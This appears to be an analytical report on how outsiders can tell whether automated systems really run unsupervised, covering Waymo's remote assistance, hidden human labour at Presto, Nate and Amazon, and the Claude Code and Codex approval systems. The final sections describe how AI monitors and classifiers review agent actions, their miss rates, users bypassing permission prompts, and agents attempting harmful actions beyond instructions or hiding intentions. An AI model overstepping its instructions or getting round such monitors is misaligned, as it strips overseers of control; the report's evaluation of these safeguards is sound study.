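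Waymo's driverless mileage grew slowly at first, then very quickly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites Waymo's figures of 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, mileage rose from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years. By February 2026, the company had passed 200 million miles in total, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

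Waymo was available in 14 cities by 1 September 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The best recent figures on use come from California, where the CPUC requires companies to file quarterly data. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city.

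Announcements about access are less precise than they seem. Holt reported on 1 September that rides in San Diego and Tampa were open to the public, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) did not announce until 14 October that "anyone" there could download the app and hail a car.

An empty driver's seat is much harder to fake than a disengagement figure. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, and if a child runs out, nobody aboard can brake. A remote worker sees the street over a slightly delayed video link and may not be watching that car. If the software is not good enough, the car will hit things, and the company will face lawsuits, regulators and news coverage. A company making a false claim risks more with every mile its cars drive, which makes the empty seat a good costly signal. Anyone on the pavement can also look through the window and see that the seat is empty.

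A short demonstration with a few empty cars is weak evidence that they are safe. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. A robotaxi ten times worse than that would still have about a 67% chance of completing a 10,000-mile demonstration without such a crash. Mileage on Waymo's current scale is much stronger evidence. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, over which a car ten times worse than a human driver would have had about 1,350 police-reported crashes. Hubbard's figures show 201 collisions, even though the CPUC counts any contact, however minor.

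Reversals are visible too. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned them at the end of July. Riders noticed immediately, because trips took longer or were unavailable.

### Insurance claims and crash records

An empty driver's seat shows that nobody in the car is supervising it, but not that removing the driver was a good idea. To judge that, outsiders need records of harm, preferably from someone other than the operator.

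The reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers by counting third-party liability claims, demands for compensation from people outside the insured vehicle or its policy. This has a big advantage over counting disengagements, because the injured party decides whether to file. The human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims on privately owned cars in the same zip codes, covering 125 billion miles. Waymo (2023) announced the first results, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles.

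Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. These results are striking but based on very few claims, since 0.78 per million miles over 3.8 million miles is three claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also criticizes the baseline, because Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured people drove each year.

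A larger version of the study followed in late 2024, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected at the human rate, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety equipment, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Waymo employees wrote both studies with Swiss Re employees, and Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage data. Swiss Re also has an interest, and one of its executives said in Waymo's announcement that insurers' support would "spur widespread adoption" of the technology. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want a check from someone outside both companies.

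The IIHS study is the best such check so far, as none of its three authors works for Waymo. They took the crash reports that federal rules require, removed duplicates, and read the descriptions of 977 incidents. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024:

| Area | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
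|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on only two crashes and can be ignored. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was only half as large as in Phoenix. As with the freeway example, this raises the concern that the overall figure might come from where the cars drove, but it mostly doesn't. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's own mileage in each city shrinks the overall gap only from 68% to about 67%.

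The study also couldn't correct for road type, because it had no mileage broken down that way. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo had 81% fewer crashes involving injury or death, but about half of its crashed cars had nobody inside to be hurt. The mileage still came from Waymo. It is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers this figure, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nobody can repeat the study for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing types of crash instead of rates, so it can cover every company but can't rank them.

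Insurance claims and crash records support the view that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the places studied. But low claim and crash rates on their own are weak evidence of unsupervised operation, because a car with an attentive safety driver should also have few crashes. The rates become informative when the driver's seat is known to be empty.

### Do remote workers still supervise the cars?

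Waymo employs staff who help its cars remotely, and critics argue that the company has simply moved the safety driver to an office. Whether the critics are right depends on what the remote staff do.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. A remote assistant does not drive, but gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, a car may stop at a street half blocked by cones and request help. The assistant looks at the camera images and tells the car whether it can pass, but the car still steers and detects pedestrians itself.

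That makes the assistant an approver, which in the five user roles is someone who responds when the system is stuck. Between requests, the car makes thousands of decisions that nobody approves or watches. Because the assistant responds only when the car requests help, they cannot prevent a mistake the car has not detected.

Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, which is one every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, but the rate per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove many more miles without passengers.

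Staffing levels help check whether people are supervising the cars remotely. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, about half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, and nobody can watch 43 streets closely enough to brake in time. Answering questions is a manageable job, though, since California's total is about 73 stops an hour. At two minutes each, these would keep two or three people busy on average.

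Averages don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The Assembly's briefing records that emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo explained that many cars had sent requests for confirmation at dark junctions and that its staff had fallen behind. The critics are therefore right that the service depends on people, but the episode is also good evidence that those people were not supervising each car, because requests would not have queued if every car had its own attentive remote driver.

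California has since required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. It also requires remote staff to hold a driving licence, which can be foreign.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, also ran cars without safety drivers in 2023. That November, The New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that the company had 1.5 operations staff per car. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars, and that the cars resolved many requests on their own before anyone acted. Cruise's figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's much lower rate of one stop every 206 miles, because Cruise counted requests for help, some of which the cars made as a precaution, while Waymo's figure counts stops.

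The federal crash database does not settle the comparison between Waymo and Cruise. Teoh and colleagues found that every driverless Cruise crash in it had a code for a remote operator or assistant, while every driverless Waymo crash had the code "none". Yet both companies used remote assistants. The database also does not distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

On 2 October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the person 20 feet, and remote help did not prevent it. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash to officials by not showing them the end of the video. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The absence of safety drivers correctly indicated that Cruise's cars were unsupervised, but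 it was a poor guide to whether they were ready for that. An operator with serious doubts would still hesitate to remove drivers at scale, because Cruise's collapse shows how large the penalty can be.

Tesla's move to unsupervised driving was more ambiguous. When it started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the driver's seat was empty, but an employee in the passenger seat could stop the car. That September, Tesla moved these employees to the driver's seat for trips that used highways. In January 2026, it began giving some rides in Austin with no employee in the car, but riders soon filmed other Teslas following behind. In the San Francisco area, Tesla used drivers. The California Assembly's June 2026 briefing did not list it among the holders of a state deployment permit, so it could not sell driverless rides there.

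In the summer of 2025, Tesla's robotaxis had a safety monitor in the passenger seat, so a photograph of the empty driver's seat would have been misleading. From January 2026, an observer also had to check for a monitor in a car following behind. Even a ride with no monitor in sight reveals little about the rest of the fleet unless the company publishes how many of its miles it drives that way, and Tesla doesn't publish that figure.

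## Presto, Nate and Just Walk Out: automation that relied on unseen workers

Remote assistants respond to requests from robotaxis, but the cars drive themselves. At the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation, remote workers did work that the company told investors its software was doing. US prosecutors allege much the same about the shopping app Nate. Amazon also had people review purchases from its checkout-free shops, but the dispute there is about how many they reviewed and when.

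### Presto Voice

Presto sold Presto Voice, an automated order-taker for drive-through restaurants. The company went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, and investors put in about $55.5 million in the deal. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto filed five registration statements, which are legal documents for offering shares, and claimed in them that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer's restaurants.

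The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, explained how Presto's product worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on speech technology that Presto described as its own but that came from another company, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing a system it had built. It transcribed the customer's speech for a worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere, who entered the order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer, who never heard the worker.

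The original version of Presto's system could not process any order without help from unseen workers. A newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, completed some orders alone, but these workers still entered about 70% of orders. Presto's automation rates were high only because it counted interventions by the restaurant's own staff and not by these workers.

| Figure | What it measured |
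|---|---|
| 95% or more | Orders completed without help from restaurant staff, as Presto told investors |
| 85% | The same measure, averaged over all restaurants with Presto's own technology, as Presto disclosed in December 2023 |
| About 70% | Orders that an off-site worker entered, newer version |
| 100% | Orders that an off-site worker entered, original version |

A restaurant manager can use the narrow definition to judge how often kitchen staff will be interrupted, but an investor can't use it to judge whether the labour cost has gone. Presto's executives saw this problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues that quoting an automation rate to customers implied "no supervision which isn't true", and in January 2023 another complained that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work".

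Presto disclosed the off-site workers in October 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed their help. In December it admitted that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others. An analyst who covered the company's shares had not known how much of the work people did before reading the November filing.

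In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had made false and misleading statements and ordered it not to do so again. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances and cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then Presto had announced a "Pure AI" version with no off-site workers, which sends an order to restaurant staff only when the software cannot process it.

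### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let users buy from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, fill in the payment details and place the order. Investors put in more than $40 million. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" at the time Nate was claiming to automate purchases. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders by hand.

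The SEC's parallel civil complaint (2025) describes how Saniger misled investors who tried to check his claims. In February 2020, one investor asked him how often a human needed to get involved. He replied with a "success" rate of 93% to 97%, which excluded failed credit cards and sold-out items and assumed users who represented "the entire world". According to the complaint, people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time.

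The same investor had an employee try the app, and the purchase went through. This was almost worthless as evidence of automation, because a purchase looks the same to the buyer whether software or a worker in the Philippines fills in the form. Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that staff could complete those investors' later orders promptly. Slow orders might otherwise have revealed the manual work, because Saniger had told another investor that an average order took 10 seconds, and manual orders took much longer. Someone timing purchases from an account that Nate didn't recognise would have had a better chance of noticing the delay.

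Few employees knew either. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, an employee told Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". That autumn Nate began using bots, simple programs that can shop only on websites they have been prepared for. By the end of 2021 the bots were completing a significant portion of orders, but they were not the technology that investors had paid for.

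A natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of purchases. Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup, according to the indictment, which PhilSTAR Life quotes. In June 2022, the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and a conference was set for 5 November. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), calls it the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.

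### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to detect what shoppers take, and charges them after they leave. Theo Wayt of The Information reported in May 2023 that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India in mid-2022 whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50, according to Wayt's account in Retail Insight Network.

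Few people noticed Wayt's report until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The story then spread in a much cruder form that went well beyond what Wayt had reported. *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*, published by Pixel Envy, quotes the technology site Gizmodo as saying that the cashiers had been "simply moved off-site" and watched customers as they shopped.

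Amazon replied that its staff label data to improve the system and do not watch live video to produce receipts. It acknowledged elsewhere that they also validate a "small minority" of visits. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that a person may check the video before Amazon issues a receipt if the software is unsure what a shopper took. Kumar thought that 700 in 1,000 sounded high, but agreed that Amazon had labelled a "significant portion" of early transactions in its large stores. He said this labelling did not happen while the receipts were being generated.

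Wayt's figure and Amazon's "small minority" conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales doesn't necessarily mean that staff reviewed 700 of the sales, although Blue Book Services, in *Amazon walks away from Just Walk Out technology*, and others reported it that way. If staff reviewed each sale they checked twice, for example, they checked only 35% of sales. Amazon's "small minority" also excludes labelling done after the receipt was sent, and it describes Amazon's practice in 2024, nearly two years after the period in Wayt's report.

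Only the checks made before the receipt was sent count as supervision, because later ones could not stop a wrong charge. Labelling the video a week later is closer to an audit. The extent of supervision therefore depends on the share of receipts that waited for a person, which Kumar refused to give. Fortune (2024) reported that receipts arrived between a few minutes and several hours after the shopper left. A queue for human review would explain the delay, but so would slow computing, and Amazon was working on faster hardware at the time.

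### Where ordinary practice becomes fraud

Using people while a system improves is normal and often sensible. They label video to train the software and check doubtful receipts to protect shoppers. Even Presto's arrangement would have been acceptable if the company had described it accurately. The SEC's case was about what Presto told investors, not its use of people.

After the June 2022 article, Saniger claimed that Nate used people only for payment risks, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases", according to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the charges. Many honest companies could say the same, so you can't tell from such a description whether a vendor is hiding how much work people do. If the vendor also states what share of tasks people complete, others can later test that claim.

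Nisli (2026) draws the line between a founder's optimism and securities fraud at fabrication. That fits the case against Saniger, who allegedly knew the truth or recklessly ignored it. But the rule Presto broke also covers negligence, so a company that sincerely expects its software to work next year can still break the law by telling investors it works now.

### Agent washing and recent enforcement

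Regulators use "AI washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", for exaggerated claims about AI. Agent washing is a newer variety, in which a vendor relabels ordinary software, such as a scripted chatbot or a fixed sequence of automated steps, as an AI agent. It does not require hidden workers. If a program has reset passwords unattended for ten years, renaming it an agent makes unsupervised agents look more common even though the software is the same. Surveys that count the companies "using agents" are especially likely to overcount for this reason.

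The main enforcement action over an agent product so far is against Air AI, which advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer-service staff. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in August 2025, alleging that the company misrepresented its product's performance and the earnings buyers could expect, and that it falsely promised refunds. The refund allegation is a reason for caution about guarantees, since they cost a vendor nothing if it doesn't intend to honour them. The suit was possibly the first consumer-protection case about the marketing of agentic AI, according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025). In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement that bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities. It included an $18 million judgment, but the defendants could not pay it and will hand over only $50,000, CFO Dive reports.

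Two other cases from August 2026 involved similar claims. The SEC settled with the start-up GenesisAI, which it had accused of presenting non-binding memoranda with other companies as partnerships (SEC, 2026). A California jury convicted Japheth Dillman of wire fraud and conspiracy (Faridi, 2026, *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*). Dillman had falsely told investors that a cryptocurrency start-up's automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement (Law360, *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*).

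### Evidence that hidden workers leave behind

Using Presto's or Nate's product did little to expose the hidden labour behind it. Nate's demonstrations succeeded, and Presto had real restaurants as customers. A long customer list is evidence that people want the result, but it doesn't show whether software or workers produce it. An automation rate, even one as precise as Presto's 95%, is uninformative unless the vendor defines what counts as an intervention and includes everyone who might intervene.

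A company's costs are more revealing, because it has to pay the workers. Presto and Nate both used contractors, so an investor would also need to look beyond employee numbers for payments to call centres and outsourcing firms. Suppose a contractor costs $6 an hour and enters 30 orders an hour, which is 20 cents an order. The bill is $2,000 a day for 10,000 orders and $20,000 for 100,000. Software also costs money to run, but if the labour cost per order stays at 20 cents as volume grows tenfold, that is a strong sign that people are still doing the work. Prices are weaker evidence, because a vendor with enough investors' money can sell below cost for years.

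Response times can also help reveal unseen workers, especially during sudden surges in demand and on public holidays where the workers live. Placing an order at night is a poor test for offshore labour, because Manila is 12 or 13 hours ahead of New York and a worker there can cover the American night during ordinary office hours. Nate's backlog after the disaster in the Philippines was a particularly good clue, because software that fills in web forms for American shoppers should not slow down when a call centre there is disrupted.

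Statements made under penalty of law deserve more trust than advertising, though Presto made its false claim in such documents. The penalties for a failing company can be slight, as they were for Presto and Air AI. Individuals risk more, since each of the two charges against Saniger carries up to 20 years in prison. The most credible legal statements are specific and damaging to the company that makes them, such as Presto's admission in December 2023 that people handled every order at most of its restaurants. A vendor that has removed its workers could state in a legal filing what share of tasks any employee or contractor checks or completes before the customer gets the result.

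## Claude Code: from asking before each action to automatic approval

The customer supervises Claude Code, so nobody has to look for hidden workers behind it. A programmer describes a task, and Anthropic's agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission by default before almost every step that could change anything. Now, by default, a second AI model makes most of those approval decisions. How far this moves Claude Code towards unsupervised operation depends on how well people supervised it before and whether they still watch it now that it rarely asks.

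### Permission prompts and the ways around them

A permission prompt shows the user one action that the agent is about to take and waits for an answer. Under the original rules described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) triggered a prompt. This made the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. It also meant that a programmer couldn't leave a large job unattended, because the agent would soon stop and wait for approval.

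Users had several ways to avoid the prompts. They could click "don't ask again" for a kind of command, or write an "allow rule" into a settings file. They could also start the program with an option called "dangerously skip permissions", which Anthropic recommended only on isolated machines. A sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer, was safer, but users had to configure it for each new ability, and it interfered with work that needed the internet.

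By June 2026, users commonly avoided the permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point skipped permissions entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions off. About half of those using the command-line version had written allow rules for shell commands, and many of these rules were broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, including deleting or uploading files.

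### What users did while prompts were the default

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study covers the last months of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

| Measure | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | New users and users with 750 sessions | About 20% to over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | New and experienced users | 5% to about 9% |
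| Median turn | Over several months | Stayed near 45 seconds |
| Longest turns (one in a thousand) | October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | August to December 2025 | 5.4 to 3.3 |

Experienced users approved fewer actions and interrupted more turns. Much of this pattern comes from how the controls work. A user who sees a bad command in a prompt can refuse it without interrupting. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop that command, so a user who is just as vigilant as before will interrupt more.

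Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of monitoring. When Claude sorted half a million interruptions by cause, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of them, and reacting to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Someone who stops a slow agent is at the keyboard, but isn't necessarily checking its work. Even at the higher interruption rate, users left about 91% of turns alone, and the data don't show whether they were satisfied with what they saw or weren't watching.

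The comparison by experience has a problem too, because people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the product and may have been more trusting from the start. Some may also have taken a while to find the automatic approval setting.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of the supervision in early 2026 therefore depended on the agent's own judgment about when to ask, which is a problem if users should be checking that judgment.

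### The argument for a deployment overhang

Anthropic offers two reasons to think that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. First, the longest turns grew steadily, whereas improvements in ability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. Second, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside the company doubled between August and December 2025, while staff intervened less.

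This evidence calls for caution. METR's five-hour estimate is for tasks that the model completes only half the time, and it is sensible for a user to closely supervise an agent that fails that often. Claude itself judged which internal tasks had succeeded. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and new users gave the agent smaller tasks.

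The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make a similar argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all earn more when customers let agents run longer. The overhang is probably real, but its size is unknown. If it is large, a change to a vendor's settings could lead people to leave agents unsupervised much more, even without a new model.

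The same study covered agents that customers build on Claude. It found that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of a million.

### The path of a tool call in auto mode

Auto mode replaces most prompts with machine review. Each time Claude Code is about to use a tool, the call goes through these steps:

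1. Fixed rules apply first. If the user or employer has written a "deny" rule that matches the action, Claude Code refuses it. If an "ask" rule matches, a person gets a prompt even in auto mode.
2. Low-risk actions go ahead without review. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, where the user can normally recover an earlier version. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Claude Code suspends the very broad ones.
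3. A separate model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews everything else and either allows or blocks it.
4. After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the decision.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running as a background script with nobody to ask, it stops.

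Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the classifier's design. A fast check gives only a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower check, in which the model reasons about the action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

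The second check also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something harmful that went beyond its instructions. The fast check missed 6.6%, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The classifier usually recognised that the action was dangerous but treated a vaguer remark by the user as permission. Under Anthropic's documented rules, a request to "clean up the repo" (the project's stored code) does not authorise overwriting a shared version of it, but a request for that exact action does. A few prohibitions, such as sending secrets or private code to outsiders, apply whatever the user asks for.

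The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. This helps, but in March the classifier was itself a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, and could miss some of the same problems as the agent.

### From option to default

| 2026 | Status of auto mode |
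|---|---|
| March | Option on the Team plan, as a research preview |
| May | Option on the individual Pro plan |
| June | Option for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans |
| By 28 September | Default for new terminal and code-editor sessions on all plans |
| Late October | Default starts to reach most other Claude apps on individual and team plans |

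Anthropic's weekly notes give the date of the May step, and Anthropic (2026) covers the June one. The August change happened on schedule, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day. Users who had set a different starting mode kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch.

In August, enterprise accounts still had to opt in to auto mode in Claude Code. Since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described its new default. Enterprise accounts therefore got the default about six weeks after everyone else. Their administrators can still choose another default or turn auto mode off.

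There is no sign yet that Anthropic has made the change for enterprise accounts in the other Claude apps. In October it promised to email their administrators first. The November entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* list several new enterprise features but not this change.

The same approach has spread to agents that customers set up to run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 4 November Claude Code's setup guide has by default given new agents' built-in tools a policy called "Judge risky actions".

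### Were people reading the prompts?

Anthropic justified the new default by arguing that machine review is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its simplest evidence is that users approved 97% of the prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. Anthropic says people stop reading prompts when they have to answer too many, which it calls approval fatigue.

The 97% figure is weak evidence on its own because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. OpenAI's machine reviewer, which isn't affected by fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

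How users respond to plans is more informative. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do push back on questions that seem worth their time. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which doesn't show that they would have noticed a danger.

For a direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode:

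| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Having the testers review the commands auto mode allowed would have stopped only six more. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

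The result is striking, but the seller of auto mode paid for the study, and the testers were not working on their own code. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, though how much more is unknown. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were the same at the start and the end. Real sessions can also run much longer.

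The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate. Every planted command was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March partly fills this gap. At that rate, an agent making 500 tool calls would have about two wrongly blocked, which is tolerable. But the March figure comes from an earlier version and from the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff, so it can't simply be combined with the 89%. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

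Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. That matters more if the agent does more work. About 86 of 100 dangerous commands would get past people like the testers, and 11 would get past auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If their agents also attempted 25% more dangerous commands, about 14 would get past auto mode. Attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold to cancel auto mode's advantage over inattentive people, though it may have no advantage over a careful reviewer.

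Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The real flagging rates could instead widen the gap, but the announcement doesn't give them.

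Users also chose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto says he checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the live systems customers rely on. That alone would make serious accidents more common in manual sessions, however well people reviewed them.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier on staged harmful actions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo kept part of the test set secret from Anthropic, which makes this a better check than most, though it is still artificial.

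On the whole, the evidence supports the claim that machine review catches obvious dangers better than tired people do, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. This advice deserves more trust than the headline figures because it doesn't help Anthropic sell the product.

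### Codex: machine review as an option

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. In its standard mode it can read files, edit them in permitted folders and run local commands without asking. It must ask a person before going beyond those limits, for instance to use the network. In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, which is off by default and sends these requests to a separate Codex agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this a "reviewer swap" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

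Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

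A session that would have stopped once every 14 actions therefore stopped about once every 3,300. The reported general reduction in stops is roughly 200-fold. Like Waymo's miles per disengagement, this rate can improve greatly without the agent getting any better. Here it changed because an automatic system, instead of the user, began answering the agent's requests for approval.

Codex's reviewer handled only about 7% of actions in this sample, because the rest ran inside the sandbox, an ordinary technical barrier that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm there unnoticed. In their tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Auto mode's figure was 89%, but the two companies used different cases,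 so the figures don't show which product is better.

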